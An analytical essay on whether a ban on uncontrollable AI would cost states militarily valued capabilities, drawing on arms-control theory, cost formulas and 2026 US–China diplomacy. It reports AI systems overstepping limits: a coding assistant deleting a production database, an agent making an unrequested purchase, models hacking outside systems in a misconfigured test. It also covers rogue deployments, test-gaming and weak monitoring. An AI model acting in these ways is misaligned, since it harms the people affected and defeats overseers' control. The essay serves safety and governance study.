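# AI loss-of-control risk and the capabilities states value militarily

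## The claim that banning uncontrollable AI costs states nothing

An AI red line prohibits an AI behaviour, capability or use regardless of its benefits. Most technology regulation weighs benefits against harms, and a large enough benefit can justify considerable risk. Since 2024, scientists, former heads of state and campaigners have urged governments to agree on red lines for the most advanced AI systems, and their proposals often include a ban on uncontrollable AI. An AI system is uncontrollable if its operators could not reliably direct, correct or stop it, whether or not it has caused harm yet.

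Supporters of a ban on uncontrollable AI often argue that the United States and China, though rivals in AI, could each sign one and lose nothing, because neither wants an AI that escapes its operators. Critics reply that a state would lose a great deal by giving up the abilities that make AI harder to control, because governments and armed forces value them. These abilities are doing AI research without people, improving successor systems, pursuing a goal for days unsupervised, and breaking into computer networks.

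### Red lines and loss of control

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign that began in September 2025, includes red lines that restrict people and others that restrict AI systems. Only a government can break a ban on handing nuclear launch authority to AI, so that ban restricts people. A ban on unauthorized self-replication restricts the AI systems, which might copy themselves without being asked.

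Fining a developer afterwards does little good if its system has permanently ended human control. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, would therefore require developers to prove before release that a system will stay within the red line, much as a nuclear plant operator must show, before starting the plant, that the probability of failure is tiny.

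Loss of control occurs when people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, or can do so only with great difficulty. Published definitions differ on how severe the loss must be. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses the term for risks from people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Read literally, this definition includes the case of a coding assistant that wiped a production database after its user had told it to change nothing. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review, uses a narrower definition that includes only cases with no clear path to regaining control.

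Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in the *Loss of Control Playbook* from the safety organisation Apollo Research, tried to settle the matter by looking at what writers on the subject describe. They went through 130 works, found 40 scenarios of lost control and judged only 12 concrete enough to price. The price, in economic damage, stands in for severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and also for persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). From this they derived three degrees:

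- *Deviation* causes some harm, below about $1.4 billion, and is easy to contain. OpenAI's agent Operator once bought an item when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. None of the 12 scenarios is this mild, and Stix and colleagues do not count deviation as loss of control.
- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage that people can contain, perhaps at great cost. Eight scenarios belong here. In one, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, hospitals and ports slow to a crawl, and people pull the systems offline while the AI resists removal.
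- *Strict loss of control* is total and permanent. The remaining four scenarios belong here, and all of them end in human extinction.

The $1.4 billion comes from a 2011 US homeland-security assessment, adjusted for inflation. It is a crude measure because it uses one dollar figure for both severity and persistence, so it cannot distinguish a huge but brief accident from a smaller one that nobody can end. The two upper degrees are still useful because a government has different reasons to fear each.

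Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line, and they cannot reliably tell what aims a trained system has picked up. If those aims differ from the intended ones (researchers call this misalignment), an advanced system might resist correction, because almost any aim becomes harder to reach once someone switches the system off or retrains it. The system need not be malicious or conscious for this to happen. Stix and colleagues add that solving alignment would not end the danger, since an ordinary malfunction could do similar damage once people have given AI enough access to things that matter.

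There is some evidence of this behaviour. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that in September 2026 the leaders and ministers of 21 countries, with the European Commission, wrote that capable AI systems had recently escaped safety tests, exploited security vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. It is much less clear how likely such episodes are to grow into bounded or strict loss of control. Stix and colleagues think society will very likely face a loss-of-control threat eventually, but they do not estimate the probability of any particular scenario.

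### The Beijing statement and the Global Call

In March 2024 scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere met in Beijing under the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings on catastrophic AI risk. Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval and help, unduly increase its own power, give substantial help to designers of weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its readiness to do any of these. To enforce these limits, the scientists suggested that governments register models and training runs above certain thresholds, and that access to global markets depend on an international audit of each country's rules.

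Three of the five lines (self-copying, cyberattack and deception) forbid AI systems from having a capability, even if nobody ever uses it. For cyberattack that is a large demand, since a military cyber command may want to keep that capability in reserve.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* followed on 22 September 2025, at the opening of the UN General Assembly's high-level week. The French Center for AI Safety started it with The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. More than 200 prominent people signed at the launch, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and more than 300 have now signed. They ask governments for an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines", with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The Call endorses no particular line and leaves the choice to scientists and diplomats. In the discussion under the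 launch post, an organiser explained that the text omits the word "extinction" because it would have kept most heads of state and organisations from signing. The organisers instead chose to refer to the loss of meaningful human control, which they regard as the precursor to most of the worst outcomes.

The organisers argue that red lines are feasible because they are "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree", since even bitter rivals share an interest in avoiding disasters that would cross their borders. They cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, which governments negotiated during the Cold War. This is a claim about shared interest, and acting on a shared interest can still require sacrifices. But the organisers also promise that red lines will let safe innovation continue, and other writers go nearly as far. AI Frontiers' *America First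 Meets Safety First* argues for working with China on catastrophic risk and assures readers that Washington can do so "without giving up on vigorous competition". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing*, written after an April trip to Shanghai and Beijing, presents loss of control as a common cause for the United States and China.

Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* is more cautious, suggesting that red lines might enter the dialogue eventually, after gradual confidence-building has restored some trust. Trust has to come first when signing means giving something up, so this order is hard to reconcile with the claim that a ban requires no sacrifice. A state that would never have built the banned system anyway needs little trust to sign, because a rival's cheating gives it no reason to start building one.

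### How the deadline stands

As of early December 2026, no such agreement exists, and the UN Secretary-General has named a later date. The organisers set an easier target in the campaign's published FAQ, where they suggested that by the end of 2026 there could be a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint ministerial statement launching them.

The year's meetings fell short of that too. The organisers had hoped that the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July, would produce a document listing red lines, but GDN Online reported that the meeting was "not intended to forge a treaty". The September statement by the 21 countries came closest. Its signatories want mandatory testing before release, and they ask UN members to consider a new body that would convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. As Stanciuc notes, the United States, China,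 Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. In November Donald Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, though China's record of their meeting adds little detail (jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026). On 23 November, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). That gives states until late 2027, and the framework need not prohibit anything.

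The missed deadline is weak evidence that a ban would make states give up something they value. Fifteen months is very little time for a treaty, and the September statement asked for testing and possible outside supervision, which a government might dislike even if it did not want to build uncontrollable AI. Still, a ban that required no sacrifice should be among the easier agreements to sign, and the two countries with the most advanced AI have not put one in writing.

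### The argument in premises

Spelled out, the case for a costless prohibition (a ban under which a state gives up nothing it would otherwise have built or used) has three premises:

1. No state wants AI it cannot control.
2. Giving up what one does not want costs nothing.
3. A ban can cover uncontrollable AI without covering anything states do want.

Therefore a ban on uncontrollable AI costs states nothing.

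The conclusion follows if all three hold, so a critic has to find fault with one of them.

The claim that states do not want to lose control of AI has good support, at least in what governments and official outlets say. jacquesthibs describes a November 2026 warning in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. But the same article did not call for slowing down. A government may dread losing control of its AI and still accept some chance of it, particularly if it expects a rival to develop the technology first. *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), describes both attitudes, saying that great powers want to exploit AI for their own advantage and that "no responsible country wants to unleash catastrophic risk".

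The strength of premise 1 also depends on the degree of loss. Strict loss of control would destroy the state that caused it along with everyone else, and Stix and colleagues infer that every nation has an interest in stopping the others from causing it. But the damage from bounded loss of control might fall mostly on one country, or on an enemy, and military planners could treat it like other accidents they know how to survive. So premise 1 is strongest for the four of the 12 concrete scenarios that end in extinction, and weaker for the other eight.

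A ban can burden a state through inspections and lost options even if the state has no use for what is banned, so Premise 2 is less obvious than it looks.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which would hold if uncontrollable AI were a separate product like nerve gas, with its own factories and few other uses. Critics argue that the risk comes from the same abilities that make a system valuable, so a rule that removes the risk also removes much of the value. The degree to which this happens is called coupling. It is an empirical question, and coupling may well be high for one capability and low for another.

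### The dilemma for whoever drafts the ban

A treaty could forbid states to lose control of an AI system. Every government could sign it, since none plans to lose control. But inspectors would find no violation until control had been lost, when a report would be of little use and, in the strict case of loss of control, nobody would be left to penalise. Stix and colleagues also warn that loss of control can be gradual, so that nobody can say when it happened.

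The drafters can instead forbid the capabilities that come before the disaster, which an inspector can test for in time. The Call's organisers favour this approach. When asked why they had no line against superintelligence, one of them replied that the line on self-improvement was there to catch its precursors. A commenter under the launch post pointed out that AI companies already use AI to write code and run evaluations, and asked which of these uses the line would forbid. The commenter suggested measuring how well AI agents handle long real-world tasks, such as running a small business or managing a software project, and drawing the line somewhere on that scale. An inspector could check such a line, but past some point it would also forbid work that businesses and governments will pay a great deal for.

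Stix and colleagues found that researchers have not agreed which capabilities a system needs to cause loss of control, or at what level those capabilities become dangerous. The drafters of a ban therefore do not know where to set the limit. If they want a margin of safety, they must set it low, which would prohibit more of the capabilities states value.

One of the Call's sample lines seems to avoid both options. It would forbid the development of AI that people cannot shut down at once if they lose meaningful control of it, which targets controllability rather than capability. But compliance is hard to prove. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* considers whether developers of current language models can demonstrate that their systems will stay within a red line, and answers "probably they cannot", because the models' inner workings are opaque and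 because models trained to imitate people may pick up something like an urge for self-preservation. An inspector who insisted on proof would have to forbid most of today's leading systems, at enormous cost to their owners, while one who accepted a successful test of the off switch would pass nearly all of them, including any that behave well only during testing.

Stix and colleagues propose to leave capabilities aside for now and restrict where people deploy AI systems, what tools they connect, and what permissions they grant. A state could then keep a powerful model but limit its use. But the tightest restrictions would apply in what they call high-stakes settings, such as critical national infrastructure, the military, and AI research and development.

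## What a prohibition costs a state

A prohibition costs a state the difference in value, as its own government judges it, between the future it would have had without the ban and the future it has under it. The cost of restrictions that bear hardest on armed forces and AI laboratories therefore depends on what the state would otherwise have done. Losing a weapon that nobody has built yet can count as a cost, but a ban on something the state was never going to build costs it nothing, however frightening the thing is.

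People who call a ban costless can mean three different things:

- A ban is *free* if the state gives up nothing it wanted. A landlocked country loses nothing by promising not to build battleships.
- A ban is *compensated* if the state gives up something it values and its rival gives up as much. Two naval powers that each scrap ten battleships both have smaller fleets, but neither has gained on the other.
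- A ban is *worth it* if the state comes out behind even after counting its rival's restraint, and still prefers the ban because it makes a disaster less likely.

Only a free ban is costless in the strict sense that the argument about uncontrollable AI requires. Some of the evidence that the argument's supporters cite fits the other two kinds of ban better. The Global Call's organisers cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which was not free for every state that joined. West Germany had a large civilian nuclear industry, and in 1967 its officials worried that treaty inspectors would spy on that industry for the Soviet Union.

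### A formula for the cost

A simple formula separates the parts of the cost:

Net cost = F − R + E

F is the value of the capability the state forgoes. R is what the state gains because its rival holds back too. E is exposure, the harm from secrets that foreign inspectors learn while checking compliance.

The formula excludes the danger that the ban removes. The government compares that danger with the net cost afterwards. If the formula included it, a ban that removes a great danger at a high cost would look the same as a ban that costs nothing.

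Suppose a country's planners score everything in points of national advantage, and they are considering three versions of a ban on AI systems that improve their successors without human direction. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Version of the ban | F | R | E | Net cost | Sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers only systems that neither country would have built | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Free |
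| Also covers research agents that both countries' laboratories use; each side checks with its own spies and satellites | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 | Compensated |
| Same coverage, with foreign inspectors in the laboratories | 40 | 40 | 15 | 15 | Worth it, if the danger falls by more than 15 |

If the planners think the version of the prohibition with inspectors reduces the danger of losing control of AI by 25 points, they should expect signing to leave the country 10 points better off. If they think it reduces the danger by only 10 points, they should refuse to sign.

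A state may choose inspectors because it doubts that its rival will comply without them. The version without inspectors has a net cost of zero only if the rival keeps its promise, which makes its restraint worth the full 40 points. If the planners give an unwatched rival an even chance of complying, R drops to 20 and the net cost of that version rises to 20, which is more than the 15 that inspection costs.

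The free and compensated versions both come to zero, but only the compensated one depends on trust, because an honest country loses 40 points if its rival cheats.

A prohibition can burden one side more than the other. A country that leads in AI may give up more than it gains from a weaker rival's restraint, while the weaker rival may even gain overall. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) counts advantage, along with disarmament and stability, among the main reasons for negotiating limits on arms, and finds that policymakers have often pursued several of these aims in one treaty. So a government's willingness to sign does not prove that a ban imposes no losses, because the government may expect those losses to fall on the other side.

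### Why states gave up some weapons and kept others

Governments cannot estimate the terms in the formula with any confidence, but the history of arms control gives some idea of which ones matter. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), by Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, weighs a weapon's military value against its perceived horror. Horror here includes cruel injuries, indiscriminate killing and threats to political stability.

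Scharre and Lamberth think military value matters most in whether states give up a weapon. Most states have given up poison gas, but the nuclear powers have kept nuclear weapons, which cause far more suffering, because they give a decisive advantage. States do sometimes renounce a weapon that works, since even the threat of gas forces enemy troops to fight in masks that slow them down and spoil their aim. The ban on lasers that permanently blind people required states to give up much less, because armies can still use "dazzlers", which blind people temporarily and serve much the same purpose on the battlefield.

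CNAS also summarises the work of the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who names eight factors that influence whether a weapons ban succeeds. Six can help a ban:

- the weapon causes needless suffering;
- it is inherently indiscriminate;
- the ban is narrow and clear;
- it builds on an existing treaty;
- campaigners and the public support it, though Crootof considers this far from decisive;
- enough states join, including the ones that make the weapon.

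The other two factors, proven military usefulness and being the only means to some end, count against a ban. A ban on uncontrollable AI might do well on indiscriminate harm, but it does poorly on clarity and existing treaties. How it does on usefulness depends on how much valuable AI it covers.

States at war have mostly restrained themselves only when their enemies did the same. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* cites James Morrow's research on 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. "Unilateral restraint is rare," Morrow concluded. Early in the Second World War, Germany and Britain both refrained from bombing each other's cities. That restraint ended in August 1940, when German bombers flew off course and hit central London, and Britain bombed Berlin in return. A ban on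 AI behaviour would be unusually vulnerable to such accidents, because an AI system might break the ban without anyone in its government wanting it to.

Lamberth and Scharre also suggest that a weapon may be easier to ban before armed forces come to rely on it. If so, F grows each year a ban is delayed.

Uncontrollable AI differs from most weapons in these histories because it would endanger the side that built it. In a small precedent from the First World War, Germany withdrew its saw-backed bayonet without a treaty, after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing captured soldiers who carried one. Germany lost very little, since an ordinary bayonet works about as well. But the benefits states hope to get from advanced AI are closer to those they got from nuclear weapons.

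### Inspection and secrecy

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states reject arms control mainly because inspections could make them easier to attack. An inspector who confirms that a military base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack the base. This would explain why rivals keep arming, even though arming is expensive and they could save the money by negotiating the outcome that their arms would have produced anyway. The usual explanation is fear of cheating, but a state can prove its honesty by letting inspectors in.

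In their model one state may arm in secret while the other watches. A deal holds only if the would-be cheater stands to lose at least as much as it stands to gain. Leaving out the discount that the model puts on future payoffs, the condition is:

[p + q(1 − p)] × S ≥ p × G − k

- p is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period.
- q is the chance that the watcher detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded.
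- S is the saving from the deal, which the watcher can use to reward compliance.
- G is what the cheater gains from having the new weapon, compared with getting caught.
- k is what the attempt costs.

The left side is the reward the cheater expects to lose. It includes p because a successful attempt becomes known anyway. The right side is the expected gain from cheating. The faster a state could arm and the more it would gain from the weapon, the higher q has to be. This makes software harder to limit, because a state can copy and change it quickly.

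A state raises q, the chance that its cheating would be detected, by allowing more inspection. But past some point the inspecting state learns so much that it would rather attack or out-arm its rival than keep the deal. A deal therefore requires enough inspection to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspected state is no longer safe. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, no deal is possible, even though both states would be better off with one.

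Coe and Vaynman's clearest case is Iraq. By 1996 it had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, though it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the outside world, which contributed to the 2003 war. The great powers had more success limiting large warships between the world wars, because spies could verify the limits and no state had to admit inspectors.

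In the model, if inspection exposed nothing, a deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon, because both sides would save the cost of arming. F would then matter much less than Scharre and Lamberth think. But this result does not transfer easily to AI. Arms in the model only strengthen a state against its rival, while AI research also produces medicines, software and economic growth. A rival's restraint could cancel the military part of F, but the state would still lose the civilian part.

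Domestic politics also affects whether states can reach a deal. Vaynman argues in a later book that a change of leader or social unrest can make agreement possible by creating uncertainty. Rivals that had relied on informal understandings then hedge with lightly monitored agreements, while rivals that had expected deception take a calculated risk on intensive verification.

### Where frontier AI falls

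Technologies differ in how close an inspector must get and how much else the inspector learns in the process. Scholars who study dual-use technology (technology with both military and civilian uses) look at two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell the military use from the civilian one, and inspectors need to see more when it is low. Integration is how widely a state's armed forces and economy use the technology, and whatever inspectors see reveals more when it is high.

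Agreement has been hardest where a technology is widely used and its military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart. American and Soviet negotiators failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons, partly because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock with one to wreck it. Agreement has been easier where only one of these conditions holds. Ships are widely used, but battleships are easy to tell from freighters, so the naval powers could limit battleships in 1922 without inspectors. An enrichment plant can make fuel for a reactor or for a bomb, but such plants are separate from the rest of the economy, so a state can let inspectors in without revealing much about its tanks or its car industry.

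Frontier AI has both problems. The same model can help a bank fix its software or help an intelligence agency break into the bank, and the difference lies in its instructions and permissions, which satellites cannot photograph. Companies and armed forces also increasingly build on the same kinds of model. An inspector who studied one closely enough to establish its purpose might learn its owner's trade secrets, and perhaps the weaknesses of military systems that depend on it, so E is high. R is also doubtful, because the inspected state could change the software after the inspectors left, far faster than it could build a missile. Lamberth and Scharre consider continuous monitoring as a remedy but warn that a harmless update just before a conflict could set off an alarm.

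Detecting a large computing cluster is much easier than determining a model's purpose. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks, in buildings that draw a great deal of electricity, and a few countries control the equipment needed to make the chips. Lamberth and Scharre therefore regard large-scale computing as a part of AI that states might be able to track. But observers who find a busy cluster cannot tell from it whether the finished model will design proteins or break into power grids. And once training ends, a copy of the model can run on far less hardware, which is harder to find.

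When a purpose is hidden, drafters can ban something visible that is broader than what worries them. If states feared swarms of small intelligent drones, Lamberth and Scharre suggest, they could prohibit all small armed drones, since nobody can tell from outside how intelligent a drone is. Similarly, some Cold War treaties limited whole classes of missiles, whether or not they carried nuclear warheads. A broader ban needs less inspection, so E falls, but it also covers things states want for other reasons, so F rises. A limit on computing power would have this drawback on a large scale, because so much of what AI does depends on large clusters.

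### What the United States and China have agreed so far

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). Neither government had announced any wish to give that decision to a machine, and the United States had already endorsed human control in its 2022 nuclear policy review. The agreement provides for no inspections. F, R and E are all close to zero, so each state gives up almost nothing by making this commitment.

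It is also very narrow, leaving both countries free to use AI to detect an attack, recommend targets and advise the person who decides. Lonergan sees new and potentially destabilising risks as AI enters the decision-making of two nuclear powers, even if people keep control of the weapons.

Little further cooperation followed for a year and a half, according to The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* (2026). Donald Trump then visited Beijing in May 2026, and the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

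When Xi came to the White House in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about incidents. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work, but the Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Each government therefore gives up at most a little secrecy, and can decide for itself how much.

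Lonergan judges that the September measures would not restrain AI innovation in either country or change the balance of AI power between them. They also lack enforcement and verification. Lonergan classes them as confidence-building measures (voluntary steps that help rivals avoid accidental escalation) rather than arms control. That seems right, because the measures prohibit nothing and F is therefore zero. Even so, they fit poorly with Trump's public position. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that he was publicly rejecting guardrails while the talks went on.

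Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and Trump's phrase "joint guardrails" comes from that meeting. The only real detail came from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose summary was that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

A strict reading of the rule would slow armed forces that want to react at machine speed, because they would have to wait for a person. But the rule's effect depends on what "major" means and on how much a person must do to count as involved. An officer who approved a whole campaign in advance might satisfy it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

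China has not publicly committed even to that much. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's call for both countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, but does not mention joint guardrails or military decisions. Bessent did not describe the understanding as a sacrifice. AsiaOne quotes him saying that it had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. Trump opposed global regulation of AI on the day of the meeting, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

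So neither country has clearly given up anything it wanted. This is only weak support for the argument that a prohibition requires no sacrifice, because governments tend to sign the agreements that demand least of them first. F would be much larger for a ban that covered military capabilities. Lonergan lists intelligence analysis, targeting, command and control, and autonomous manoeuvre among the advantages that armed forces expect from AI. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's latest five-year plan calls for the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology.

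Beijing might still decide that a ban is worth the sacrifice. The best evidence for this is the November essay in *Qiushi*, which appeared three days before the Shenzhen meeting. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, on the practical challenges of governing AI worldwide, 青原 (Qing Yuan, 2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. jacquesthibs cites the China analyst Matt Sheehan's view that this is the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet, but cautions that some may read it as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) had already reported in September that Chinese policymakers were preparing for some of the same risks.

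In the essay, Qing Yuan wants red lines that nobody may cross and AI that always stays under human control, but also wants governments to give industry reasonable room to experiment and to let each country choose its own way of regulating. Qing Yuan blames "certain countries" for repeated export controls that have destroyed trust and made cooperation on military AI difficult. This suggests that the danger and F are both large, and that R is doubtful because neither side expects the other to hold back. Qing Yuan proposes starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief, where neither country has much to give up.

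## How the risk and the military value are connected

A ban on uncontrollable AI is free only if it can remove the danger and leave alone the capabilities that states value. Coupling is the degree to which it cannot. With no coupling, drafters could ban the danger and F, the value a state forgoes, would stay at zero. With complete coupling, every cut in the danger would take an equal share of the value with it. Risk and value can occur together for three reasons:

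- *Direct coupling*: one capability produces both. An AI system that can find and exploit software flaws can break into an enemy's network, and could use the same skill to break out of its operator's.
- *General-ability coupling*: separate capabilities rise together because they draw on one underlying ability. An army may want only a better planner of supply routes, but the training that improves planning may also make the model better at noticing when someone is testing it.
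- *Race coupling*: competition pushes states to field systems before they understand them. The danger comes from the haste, and a state that took its time could have the same capability at lower risk.

When the risk and the military value are directly coupled, a ban on the capability also removes the value, however the ban is worded. General-ability coupling depends on how developers train their models, so it could weaken if they learned to train abilities separately. Race coupling depends on what rivals do, and would weaken if both sides slowed down.

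Some of the capabilities that researchers and companies list as dangerous are also militarily valuable. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, names eight capabilities that could cause mass harm, including offensive hacking, weapons development, AI development, persuasion and self-proliferation (a system spreading copies of itself). An intelligence agency would want several of these. The study also quotes Amazon's warning, in its safety framework, that automated AI research could speed up the development of offensive cyber methods. A military planner could read that warning as a reason to invest.

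### Capability, tendency and access

A dangerous capability does no harm by itself. The system must also act on it, and must have enough access for the attempt to succeed. The probability of losing control is therefore a product of three parts:

Risk = C × T × A

- C is the probability that the system is able to escape control.
- T is the probability that it tries, if it is able.
- A is the probability that an attempt succeeds, given the system's permissions and connections and the safeguards around it.

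Suppose C is 0.5, T is 0.1 and A is 0.4, which are invented figures. The risk is their product, 2%. Halving any one of them halves the risk, so a government could choose whichever is cheapest to reduce.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) uses nearly the same division, which it calls means, motive and opportunity. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the means to make it highly robust against security and monitoring. METR expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

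Of the three parts, only capability is inherently tied to military value. A state values a system for what it can do, so a rule that removes a capability also removes its military value. A military gains nothing from a system that tends to deceive its own operators or resist shutdown, and developers have some methods for training such tendencies away. An army may well want AI that can deceive the enemy, but that is a capability it would use under orders.

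An AI system's military value depends only on the access its task requires. A cyber agent needs a connection to the network it attacks, and a defence system that must react in milliseconds needs permission to act without human approval. Neither needs access to its own training code or permission to copy itself, so operators can withhold both without making the system worse at its job. However, an AI system that does research to improve other models may need the access that makes it dangerous.

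Four incidents at Anthropic show how much an AI system's effects can depend on what it has access to. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to attack computer systems. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the open internet, and they broke into outside organisations' systems. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

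The same skill would have done no harm in a sealed test, which suggests that the failure was in access, though this is open to dispute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, lists criticisms of the company, including a letter to Congress in which Anthropic blamed the misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, and which it later walked back. A model that realised it was on a live network and carried on anyway would have had a bad tendency as well as too much access.

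The three parts also affect each other. A system that is good at hacking can expand its own access, so A may rise with C even if nobody grants the system new permissions. A system that can tell when it is being tested can behave well until the test ends, which makes T harder to measure. A state that relies on safeguards to control a powerful system therefore has to improve them as the system improves.

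### Which part keeps the risk low today

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes claims about all three parts. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have severe misalignment that shows up everywhere and that the company has missed. It also expects its safeguards to prevent much of the possible harm, though it calls this only "somewhat likely" if the models do have such misalignment.

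Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined these claims for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They found Anthropic's report far from adequate to confidently rule out misalignment, and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

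In the formula, C was low and nobody could vouch for T or A. But states also want to raise C. A government that asked its laboratories for more capable models would weaken its main protection, the low value of C, unless tendencies and safeguards improved in the meantime.

"Limited" is relative here. In June METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5, a model covered in the August report, on 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved before. It also misread some nuanced instructions and chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR judged it likely unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, though the tasks were too few to set an upper limit on its abilities. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed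 that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic acknowledges in its report's limitations that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

The October review covers only one company. Jurkovic and colleagues call it relatively lightweight, they worked only from Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing. Still, METR's earlier study of four companies also found that what the models lacked was the means. Both assessments show that safety in 2026 depended heavily on what the models could not yet do, but neither shows that better safeguards are impossible.

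### A test for separating risk from value

Drafters could estimate how closely risk and military value are connected by listing the systems a state might build and scoring each on both. They would then look for a line that removes most of the total risk (say, at least 80%) and little of the total value (at most 20%). The scores below are invented, and each column adds up to 100.

| System | Military value | Risk |
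|---|---|---|
| Satellite-image analyst | 30 | 2 |
| Supply planner | 25 | 3 |
| Network-attack agent | 35 | 10 |
| AI researcher working without people | 10 | 85 |

A ban on the AI researcher removes 85% of the risk and 10% of the value, so these systems pass the test. F is not quite zero, but most governments would find it easy to accept. Now suppose that the planners have misjudged both columns, and that the true scores are these:

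| System | Military value | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite-image analyst | 10 | 5 |
| Supply planner | 20 | 15 |
| Network-attack agent | 30 | 30 |
| AI researcher working without people | 40 | 50 |

Banning the AI researcher now removes only half the risk and loses 40% of the military value. To remove 80% of the risk, the drafters must also ban the network-attack agent, which raises the loss to 70%. No set of bans is acceptable, because no other combination removes 80% of the risk with a smaller loss of value.

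Both tables list the same four systems, but in the second a state gains four times as much from an AI researcher that works without people. That change alone would make the systems fail the test, and two governments could disagree about the size of the gain while agreeing about every risk. The supply planner's risk also rises from 3 to 15, as it would if the planner ran on a powerful general model that had picked up other skills.

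Coupling depends partly on how finely a rule can distinguish between ways of using the same system. Suppose the AI researcher in the second table keeps 35 of its 40 points of value if a person must approve each training run, and its risk then falls from 50 to 10. Banning only the unapproved version would remove 40 points of risk and lose 5 points of value. That reduction in risk is still well short of 80%, but it gives up far less value than banning the researcher outright.

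The test is much easier to run on invented numbers than on real ones. Nobody has reliable scores for either risk or military value, and armed forces would keep their own estimates of military value secret.

### One general ability or many

Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI models, offer some evidence on whether the risk and the military value are connected through general ability. If a single ability explained performance on all benchmarks, a model that did well on one would do well on the rest.

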